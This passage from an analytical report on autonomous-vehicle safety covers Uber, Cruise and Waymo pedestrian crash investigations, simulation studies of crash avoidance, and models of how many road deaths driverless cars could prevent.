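Zoox, which Amazon owns, reported five injury crashes over the same seven months, and May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several small cities, reported two. Some of those vehicles had a safety driver on board. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the wheel, and the hand stopped the car from steering itself. These counts mean little without the number of miles each company's vehicles drove.

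China has fleets on a similar scale to Waymo's. Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about crashes. Outsiders therefore hear only about failures too large to hide, such as the shutdown in Wuhan in April 2026, when Apollo Go cars stopped across the city and several crashes seem to have followed.

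These companies may not match Waymo's record, because they use different sensors and software and decide for themselves when a car is ready to drive alone. Cruise had California permits, a large fleet and its own favourable benchmark, but it withdrew its driverless cars in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. In the IIHS study, 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough to be police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. These percentages don't measure how often Cruise's cars crashed, but they give no reason to treat the two fleets as interchangeable.

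Even Waymo's results may not hold everywhere its cars go. The cars share software, so a bad update could change how thousands of them drive at once, which cannot happen with human drivers. Crash totals that go back to 2020 would be slow to show the change, because a new fault that doubled the rate of pedestrian injuries would add only about three crashes over the next 100 million miles.

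## Investigations of crashes between automated cars and pedestrians

Crash rates measure how often a fleet hits people, but they don't explain why. Investigators who get the data from a single crash can often work out what the car's sensors detected, how the software interpreted it and what the company did afterwards, though they can't tell how often the same failure happens.

Two American agencies conduct most of these investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause of a crash. It doesn't decide who was legally at fault, and it can recommend changes but not order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for safety defects and can force a recall. It usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, and if it later doubts that a recall worked, it can open a recall query. For driverless cars, a recall is often only a software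 update that the company sends to its fleet.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

Just before 10 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with a Level 4 system that Uber was developing. An operator sat behind the wheel and had to watch the road, so in practice the car depended on human supervision, as a Level 2 car does.

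*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs. The car had cameras, radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
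| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar detected her as an unknown object, which the software assumed was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | She became an unknown object again, partly in the car's path, and the car planned to steer around her |
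| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before any hard braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the car planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

*Shortened from NTSB.*

The radar first detected the woman when she was about 107 m away, and gentle braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped the car in about 65 m. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This omission was surprising, given that three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen away from an intersection.

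Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. If the car could still avoid the collision after the pause, it would brake. If it couldn't, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

Even without the pause, the software would have limited how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, braking within that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Braking as hard as the road surface allowed, after a 0.2-second delay, would have lowered it to about 13 mph (21 km/h). On the German risk curve, reducing the impact speed from 39 to 13 mph cuts the chance of death from 22% to under 1%.

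The operator could probably have prevented the crash. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. In a later test on the same street at night, a police officer driving the car could see a person at the edge of the road from 194 m away.

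The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and it had no manager whose only job was safety. It rarely checked the videos of its operators, but between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own AEB while its system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Volvo simulated the crash with AEB on, the car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are too optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the real car was travelling slightly above the 43 mph limit of Volvo's pedestrian braking. But even if AEB had worked only half the time, leaving it on would have been much safer.

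### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Level 4 Cruise car with nobody on board. The human driver's car had been one car length ahead of the Cruise car in the next lane, according to Carrier Management (2024). The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her another 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

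Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that three software errors caused the car's second movement. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software classified the crash as a side collision, so the car pulled over to clear the lane. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision with another vehicle, but not when a person might be under the car.

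Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues (2024) that a driverless car should also recognise a crash happening beside it. A careful driver who saw a neighbouring car hit somebody would brake at once, before knowing where the person would land.

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees, including the company's leaders, knew that the car had dragged the woman. They planned to inform officials by playing the full video. According to Cruise, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October and said that one reason was Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million for the omission and offered to pay $75,000. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report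 about the crash.

Cruise paused its driverless service in every city. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The published account of this crash is less independent than the NTSB's account of the one in Tempe. Cruise commissioned it from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm whose clients included Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that it quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about General Motors' own. The firm didn't interview any regulators.

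### The Waymo car in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Level 4 Waymo with no safety operator hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026).

Waymo says its car was travelling at 17 mph, according to Hawkins in *Waymo robotaxi hits child school santa monica nhtsa*. The car hit the child at less than 6 mph, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). Waymo claims, based on its model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

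This is plausible. If the Waymo and a human driver both braked at 8 m/s² from 17 mph, the Waymo would have had to start braking only about a quarter of a second earlier to produce that difference.

But the comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. With the same reaction time and braking, a person who had slowed to 10 mph because of the children and the parked cars would have stopped before reaching the child. The Waymo braked from 17 mph and hit the child at 6 mph. If it had been travelling at 16 mph, it would have stopped just short of the child.

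NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, which is a better question than whether it reacted quickly. The investigation also covers whether the car keeps to speed limits in school zones and what it did after the impact. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the investigation in November but reported no outcome.

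### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus while students were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation that October. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software fault allowed cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus to drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

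Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six more. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing the street. According to techyes.pages.dev's *Waymo school buses probe*, at least five of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated the software. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating around school pick-up and drop-off times, but the company refused.

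Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025, after telling NHTSA it had finished installing the fix on 17 November. It reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. But the violations continued, and NTSB is investigating incidents with Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026, one involving a bus on a special-needs route.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the recall fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March and notes that the total number of incidents is not public.

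The rate of violations per mile could have fallen sharply after Waymo replaced the software, even though most of the violations came later. The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, so that version was on the road for only about three months before Waymo replaced it. Since then, the cars have driven many more miles and schools have been watching them more closely. The later violations do show that the fix was incomplete, since a complete one would have left almost none.

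### People hit by another car first

In several recent cases, as in the Cruise crash, a human-driven car hit the pedestrian or cyclist before a driverless car was involved. An SUV first struck the man who died in Dallas in August 2026, according to *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026).

In Miami Beach that July, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into a Waymo that had already stopped. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. This is Waymo's own account, given in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Later that month in Los Angeles, a driver seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*.

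All three Waymos were Level 4. A headline or database entry that links a Waymo to an injured cyclist can mislead readers about what happened. Investigators should still check whether the driverless car could have done more to limit the harm, because the Cruise car did its worst damage after somebody else's crash.

### Pedestrians killed under driver assistance

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" steers, brakes and changes lanes, but it is a supervised Level 2 system.

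At about 2:35 am on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing a freeway on foot in Vallejo, California. The driver told police that the car's self-driving mode was on, according to *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026). Police found from the dashcam video that the car was travelling at 70 mph and braked and steered left before the impact. At least one other vehicle then hit the man, and its driver didn't stop.

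It is unclear from the published account whether the driver or the software braked, or whether either could have avoided the man. A car travelling at 70 mph needs about 61 m to stop after the brakes come on, and low-beam headlights often don't light up a person in dark clothes that far ahead.

A Tesla using the same system killed a 71-year-old woman on an Arizona freeway in 2023, and the company settled her family's lawsuit in 2026. NHTSA opened a broader investigation in October 2025, after 58 reports of Teslas ignoring traffic lights, veering into oncoming traffic or turning from the wrong lane. In June 2026, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged the agency not to judge the system by Tesla's "hand-picked metrics".

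These deaths don't show how a driverless car would perform, for the same reason that Tesla's crash rates don't. But they raise the same problem as the Tempe crash, which is that the better a system usually drives, the harder it is for a person to keep watching for its rare failures.

### Errors that recur

The software in both the Uber and Cruise cars misinterpreted a situation that the sensors had at least partly picked up. Uber's software lost track of the woman's movement, and Cruise's software classified running a person over as a side collision. Sober, attentive drivers seldom forget which way a woman pushing a bicycle is walking, or fail to realize that they have run over someone they just saw disappear under the hood.

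The Cruise car and the Waymos at school buses also both moved off too soon. After a car stops for a person, its software should require much stronger evidence to start again than it needed to stop, because moving too early can kill someone, while waiting too long usually just delays traffic by a few minutes. Engineers still have good reasons to keep driverless cars from blocking traffic, since a stopped car can cause crashes too.

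Other failures are ones that human drivers also make, such as looking at their phones, driving too fast past parked cars and passing stopped school buses. A 2023 survey of American bus drivers suggested that drivers illegally pass school buses more than 43 million times a year, or about once for every 75,000 miles that Americans drive. Nobody has counted Waymo's violations well enough to calculate a comparable rate.

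### What a software fix changes

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable. Every car that received the update had both improvements, whereas human drivers learn almost nothing when another driver kills someone. A lower hood or better automatic emergency braking on new models takes decades to spread through the cars on the road.

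Shared software also spreads faults to every car that runs it. Waymo's school-bus recall covered more than 3,000 cars for this reason, and the attempted fix had the same gaps in all of them.

It can also be hard to tell whether a fix has worked. When Cruise recalled its cars in November 2023, it estimated that a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the updated cars would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without a repeat to provide good evidence of any improvement. Companies therefore have to test fixes for rare failures mainly in simulation and on closed tracks. By contrast, cars encounter school buses often enough that companies can tell within months of driving on public roads whether a fix has worked, and Waymo's had not fully worked.

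### How much one crash should count

Human drivers kill about 18 pedestrians a day in the United States, and few of those deaths lead to a federal investigation. People who want to judge driverless cars by their overall record argue that a single crash gets attention because it is new rather than informative. That argument is reasonable for the Santa Monica crash, in which a child had a minor injury. One such injury is almost no evidence of whether Waymo's injury rate is high, because on Waymo's benchmark human drivers injure a pedestrian about once every 3 million miles, and its fleet drove more than that in an average week in early 2026.

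The opposing argument is that one failure can expose a fault in every car. NHTSA reasoned this way after the Atlanta video, concluding from the roughly two million miles Waymo's cars were driving each week that similar incidents had very likely happened before. The violations in Austin soon confirmed this. Waymo responded to the school-bus cases by citing its low rate of injury crashes, but that rate doesn't excuse a known fault that the company can fix.

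A single death is also stronger evidence of danger when a fleet has driven few miles. Uber's cars had driven roughly three million miles when one killed a pedestrian in March 2018. At the national rate of about one pedestrian death per 500 million miles, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had a 0.6% chance of killing a pedestrian over that distance. Even if city streets are four times as dangerous per mile, the chance is only about 2.4%. Several companies were testing cars at the time, and any of them could have had the first death, which weakens the inference somewhat, but the death is still good evidence that Uber's test programme was more dangerous than ordinary driving.

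A crash can also show whether a company is honest about safety. Cruise failed to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian, which was a reason to doubt its other safety figures.

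## Models of how many deaths driverless cars could prevent

Driverless cars drive too small a share of miles for anyone to measure their effect on a country's road deaths yet, so researchers rely on models. Some models estimate which crashes a driverless car could avoid. Others estimate how many lives that would save as the cars become more common, and their results depend mostly on how much driving the cars take over.

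### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), all Waymo employees, tested the company's software on fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo runs its taxi service, in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*. They began with the city's 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know the purpose of the work, reconstructed how each vehicle had moved. The researchers left out crashes with missing records or on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and vehicles unlike Waymo's, such as trucks and motorcycles, which left 72 crashes.

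They then replaced one driver at a time with the simulated Waymo. The "initiator" of a crash is the driver who made the first unexpected move, for example by running a red light, and the "responder" is the one who had to react. Because Waymo's software doesn't speed, it might have avoided some crashes just by arriving later than the human. The researchers therefore generally timed its approach so that it would collide if it took no action. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

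| | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo as initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Waymo as responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 | 3 |
| Pedestrian crashes, both roles | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist crashes, both roles | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

*The last two rows are also included in the first two.*

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. In the four less severe ones, another driver turned left across its path.

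The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it sounds because the original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned into gaps that were too small, and Waymo designs its software not to do those things. The replay also includes only crashes that humans had, so it leaves out those that only a driverless car would cause, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a replay of human crashes would not have predicted that a Cruise car would drag a woman along the road while trying to pull over.

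The pedestrian result is more informative, because in 10 of the 16 cases the Waymo had to respond to the pedestrian. Nine of those 10 pedestrians were crossing away from a crosswalk or against the traffic, and one was jogging along a 45 mph road. But the simulations mostly left out other traffic, so no queue of cars hid the pedestrian from the sensors. And with only 16 cases, a car that failed to avoid 17% of such crashes would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding them all.

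Waymo's later record on the road broadly fits these results. Its cars have had 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than expected of human drivers, whereas the simulated car had none. The reduction has been much smaller for rear-end crashes, the one type in which the simulated car did no better than the human. In both known fatal crashes, another vehicle ran into the Waymo or the queue it was in.

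### The attentive-driver model

Replaying fatal crashes with a new driver, human or machine, makes that driver look safer than it is. Somebody failed in these crashes, often because they were drunk or looking away, so an ordinary sober person in the same position would also avoid many of them. To allow for this, Waymo built a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always looking at the hazard, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict").

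The model's reaction time depends on how quickly a danger becomes clear. For each kind of conflict, engineers mark when the first surprising sign appears, such as a car edging out, and when the danger becomes unmistakable. The longer the gap between the two, the longer the model takes to respond. The researchers fitted this relationship to recordings of real drivers who were looking at the road. Once the model responds, its deceleration rises to 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds, and it can also swerve.

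*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) compared this model with Waymo's software in the Chandler crashes. Of the 39 responder cases, it excluded the three rear-end crashes, which neither could have avoided. Waymo's software had avoided 20 of the others without hard braking or steering, for example by slowing down early. In the remaining 16, the car needed an emergency manoeuvre.

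| | Avoided, of 16 | Reduction in risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 | 93% |
| Attentive-driver model | 10 | 84% |

Waymo did better because it responded earlier. In three of the six crashes that the model failed to avoid, the model hadn't begun to brake or steer before the impact. But both avoided every pedestrian and cyclist crash, so the Chandler data give no evidence that faster-than-human reactions would save more pedestrians or cyclists than sober, attentive driving within the speed limit.

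The comparison covers only the last moments before a crash, because the model starts from the speed the Waymo was already travelling, even if that speed was too fast. The same limit applies to Waymo's claim about the Santa Monica crash.

Waymo also uses the model as a pass mark for its software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the software with the model on collisions and on collisions that cause injury. Waymo currently decides how hard the test is. Engineers can make it harder by shortening the model's response times, which is like comparing the software with a quicker group of human drivers.

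### The one-third estimate

IIHS produced a much lower estimate. In about 94% of American crashes, the last failure in the chain of events is a driver's error. Because computers can also make errors, removing the driver would not necessarily prevent all of these crashes, although people often assume it would.

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, sorted the errors in more than 5,000 crashes in which somebody called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing. They assumed that driverless cars would prevent the 23% of crashes caused only by a failure to notice something and the 10% involving a driver who was drunk, asleep or otherwise incapacitated. The other 67% could remain if the cars made the same decisions as people. Planning errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions, played a part in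 41% of crashes.

The one-third figure describes a car that sees perfectly but speeds, tailgates and misjudges gaps as often as a person does, though it is often quoted as a forecast. Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds* reported that an industry group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, objected to that assumption at the time. Cicchino replied that the aim was to show what would happen if designers ignored the other errors. Transport Topics' *Study: Autonomous Vehicles Won't Make Roads Completely Safe* reported that Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, thought even a third was too optimistic.

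Waymo's record has since shown that driverless cars can prevent more than a third of crashes. IIHS's own later study found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, even though nearly all the vehicles around them had human drivers. If driverless cars also avoided every crash involving a planning error, the share of crashes prevented could rise from 33% to as much as 74%. Waymo's result is close to that, as one might expect of cars designed to obey speed limits and red lights.

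IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) warns that riders' preferences may conflict with safety, and that self-driving cars may need to drive more slowly than human drivers do where there are many pedestrians. A company that let its cars speed to satisfy impatient customers would lose much of the safety benefit.

### Detecting pedestrians and avoiding them

Some studies estimate how many pedestrian deaths better sensors could prevent. *Automated Vehicles and Pedestrian Safety* (Combs, Sandt and colleagues, 2019) estimates the share of pedestrians killed in the United States in 2015 whom different sensors could have detected in time. The share ranged from under 30% with ordinary cameras alone to over 90% with cameras, radar and lidar together. Cameras alone would have missed many victims because most die after dark.

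These are upper limits, because they assume that everyone the sensors could have detected in time would have been saved. The Uber car in Tempe detected the woman in time to stop and still killed her. Forecasts for automatic emergency braking were far too high because they were similarly optimistic. Still, the gap between 30% and 90% is a good reason not to assume that a car with only cameras would match Waymo's record at night.

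### From one car to a whole country

Suppose driverless cars take over a share *p* of the miles that people drive today. They cause a fraction *e* fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, and because they make travel easier, those miles grow by a fraction *g*. Deaths relative to today are then

(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *e*)(1 + *g*)

The first part is the deaths from driving that people still do, and the second is the deaths from driverless cars.

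| Share of miles (*p*) | Fewer deaths per mile (*e*) | Growth in those miles (*g*) | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0 | 9% fewer |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 44% fewer |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% fewer |

Driverless cars can't cut deaths by more than the share of driving they replace, however safe they are. In the first row, making the cars perfectly safe would raise the reduction only from 9% to 10%, while doubling their share of miles would raise it to 18%.

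Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it accounts for about one in every 16,000 miles driven in the United States. Even if its cars never killed anyone, replacing human drivers over that distance would prevent less than one pedestrian death a year, based on the national rate of pedestrian deaths per mile.

### How much extra driving would cancel the benefit

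Driverless cars would stop saving lives if their miles grew by *e*/(1 − *e*), the value of *g* at which (1 − *e*)(1 + *g*) equals 1.

| Fewer deaths per mile | Break-even growth in those miles |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

Waymo says on its safety page that, because its cars prevent more than 80% of injury crashes, total miles would have to rise by over 80% to increase the number of crashes. This is a mistake, and for a city with only driverless cars it understates Waymo's case. With 80% fewer crashes per mile, travel there would have to grow to more than five times its present level to increase the number of crashes. If travel grew by 80%, there would still be 64% fewer crashes (0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36).

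When driverless cars do only a little of the driving, a rise in total miles much smaller than 80% would cancel the benefit. If they replace 1% of today's miles, a 4% rise is enough. Cars with 80% fewer crashes per mile reduce total crashes as long as more than one in five of their miles replaces a mile that somebody would have driven.

Robotaxis could come closer to that limit than private cars would, because they drive empty between customers and some of their passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. If 40% of a fleet's miles are empty and half of the rest replace walking or public transport, only 30% of its miles replace car travel. Robotaxis that are 90% safer per mile would then cut deaths by 67%, rather than 90%, compared with the car travel they replace. If they are only 50% safer, deaths would rise by two-thirds.

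Evidence on extra travel also comes mostly from models. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a 2026 review in the journal *Travel Behaviour and Society* that combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average increase of 5.95% in total miles in American cities. If half of today's miles were automated and the cars were 90% safer, that increase would change the reduction in deaths only from 45% to about 44%. If the cars were just 10% safer, it would cancel the whole benefit.

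Waymo cites studies in which shared driverless cars reduce total driving, but the reduction depends on strangers agreeing to share rides. So far, Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every human-driven mile as equally dangerous. Suppose the most dangerous tenth of driving, much of it by drunk or very tired people, causes 30% of deaths. If robotaxis that are 90% safer than the average driver replaced those miles, deaths would fall by 29%, rather than the 9% the formula gives. If they mainly replaced sober commuters' trips, deaths would fall by less than 9%. Nobody yet has good data on which drivers robotaxis replace.

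Human-driven cars will also change. If better automatic braking and lower speeds made them 20% safer, switching to driverless cars would save 22% fewer lives per mile than it would today. But driverless cars' safety records should improve as there are fewer human drivers to run into them. This improvement matters more for people in cars than for pedestrians, who are usually hit by a single vehicle.

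Walking may change too. People might step out more freely in front of cars they trust to stop, or they might walk less because a cheap ride is always available. If they walked less, pedestrian deaths would fall, but the streets would be no safer for anyone still walking.

### Deploying early or waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and David Groves, a colleague at RAND, models the effects of allowing driverless cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It covers 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve and how much people travel.

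RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

According to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, launching driverless cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of the modelled scenarios over the short term, and waiting did not save more lives in any of them over the long term.

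Cars that are 10% safer would save fewer than 40 lives a year if they drove 1% of American miles. Nearly all of the 1.1 million lives saved in the model come from later decades, when the cars are 90% safer and do most of the driving. The result therefore depends on assuming that cars improve faster if companies put them on the road early, and that a strict standard would delay them by as much as 20 years.

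Waymo's history fits neither assumption well. After only 7.1 million driverless miles, its injury crash rate was 80% below that of human drivers. The company reached that rate with test drivers, simulation and a small fleet, without first selling millions of mediocre cars. Other companies may still face the choice RAND modelled, because their cars could be only slightly better than human drivers when they are ready to launch.

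Kalra herself didn't recommend launching driverless cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would, and thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between". RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the work.

### How fast the cars could spread

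RAND's timeline of 30 to 40 years for driverless cars to reach 80% of miles driven is plausible because cars last a long time. If new cars replace 6% of the fleet each year, and the driverless share of new cars rises steadily from zero to 100% over 20 years, half of the cars on the road would be driverless after about 18 years.

Robotaxis could take over miles faster than that because each one drives much more than a private car. But at 50,000 miles a year each, it would still take about 6.6 million of them to do a tenth of American driving. Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses covered about 3,000 cars. If Waymo's mileage doubled every year, it would reach a tenth of American driving in nearly 11 years.

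Forecasts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Innovation Highway Report* of when driverless cars will be widely sold and used range from 2035 to the 2050s. The Chamber is a business lobby, but this range is wide enough to include most sceptics' forecasts.

The most prominent recent national forecast covers injuries rather than deaths. Armaan Malhotra, a neurosurgery resident at the University of Toronto, and Avery Nathens, a trauma surgeon, led the study, published in *JAMA Surgery* (Howe, in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*). Driverless cars would prevent more than 67,000 injuries over the decade if they do 1% of American driving by 2035 and are 50% safer, and over a million if they do 10% and are 80% safer (Scimex, *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*).

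The blog post *Forecasting the Impact of Fully Automated Vehicle Adoption* (Fulmer, 2026) estimates that preventing a million injuries would cut the total expected over the decade by only about 3.6%. The formula above gives a similar answer. If driverless cars' share of miles rises steadily from almost nothing to 10%, it averages 5%, and 80% of that is 4%. The forecast therefore depends mainly on two assumptions. The harder one to judge is whether the cars can reach a tenth of all driving by 2035, which looks optimistic given Waymo's mileage so far.

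### Deaths that robotaxis can't reach

The formula applies only to deaths from driving that driverless cars replace. Robotaxis work in cities, and in Europe only 38% of road deaths happen in towns. The second case in the table above, in which driverless cars drive half the miles and are 90% safer, would therefore cut European road deaths by about 17% instead of 44% if it applied only in towns. For now, robotaxis could also prevent few of the deaths on American freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles.

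Vehicles other than cars also kill pedestrians and cyclists. Even if every passenger car in the EU were driverless and drove perfectly, more than half of cyclist deaths would remain. Companies are developing driverless trucks, but results from Waymo's cars are weak evidence of how safe those trucks would be, because a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car.

Private cars are the largest gap. Most people in rich countries drive a car they own, and robotaxis replace those miles only if owners leave their cars at home. Companies could instead sell driverless cars to the public, but private owners may put off a repair for months, whereas a taxi company can clean the sensors every night and take a faulty car out of service. Owners may also want a car that will break the speed limit.

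Together, these limits could leave most of a city's road deaths unprevented. Suppose a city has 30 road deaths a year, 24 of them in crashes involving cars. If robotaxis replace 30% of car miles, are 80% safer per mile and drive 20% more miles than they replace, the city would have between five and six fewer deaths a year, a reduction of about 18%. That would be a large reduction for one technology, but 24 or 25 people would still die each year.

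### The case for deploying fast

Supporters of rapid deployment argue that caution also leads to deaths, although nobody can identify the victims. If cars that are 90% safer did a tenth of American driving, they would prevent nearly 600 pedestrian deaths a year, so each year of delay in reaching that point would mean about that many more deaths.

In May 2026, the doctors Jonathan Slotkin and Eric Topol organised an open letter urging governments to remove obstacles to driverless cars, Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reported. The letter, Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths*, cites the 85% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death over Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. Its signatories treat crash victims, and it invites other health workers to sign before it goes to the White House and Congress.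 Veronique de Rugy makes the case more combatively in Reason's *The people fighting technology that could save thousands of lives* (2026). She accepts that automation will destroy some jobs and expects it to create others.

The argument is strong for Waymo, whose record is good enough that blocking it from a city similar to those it already serves would probably lead to more injuries. The argument is much weaker for driverless cars in general, because a law that allowed every company to operate would include companies that don't publish their mileage, and there is no evidence that their cars are any safer, let alone 90% safer.

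### The case for aviation-style rules

Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by people who lost relatives in crashes, wants regulators to treat driverless cars like airliners. In *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Conner (2026) writes that flying is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger mile. Conner credits this to backup systems, detailed incident reporting and independent certification before an aircraft carries passengers. American carmakers instead certify their own vehicles.

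The group's proposed "Gain & Guard Rule" would require driverless cars to be at least 10 times safer than human drivers on average, and no less safe than human drivers in any of the conditions the cars are approved for, such as rain or darkness. The second requirement, which is the more original, would stop a company from offsetting a poor record around school buses with an excellent one on quiet streets.

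Whether Waymo already meets the first part depends on which crashes count. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 19 times fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers and 13 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes, but only seven times fewer for cyclists and five to six times fewer injury crashes overall. The last figure includes many crashes in which somebody ran into a Waymo, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count those.

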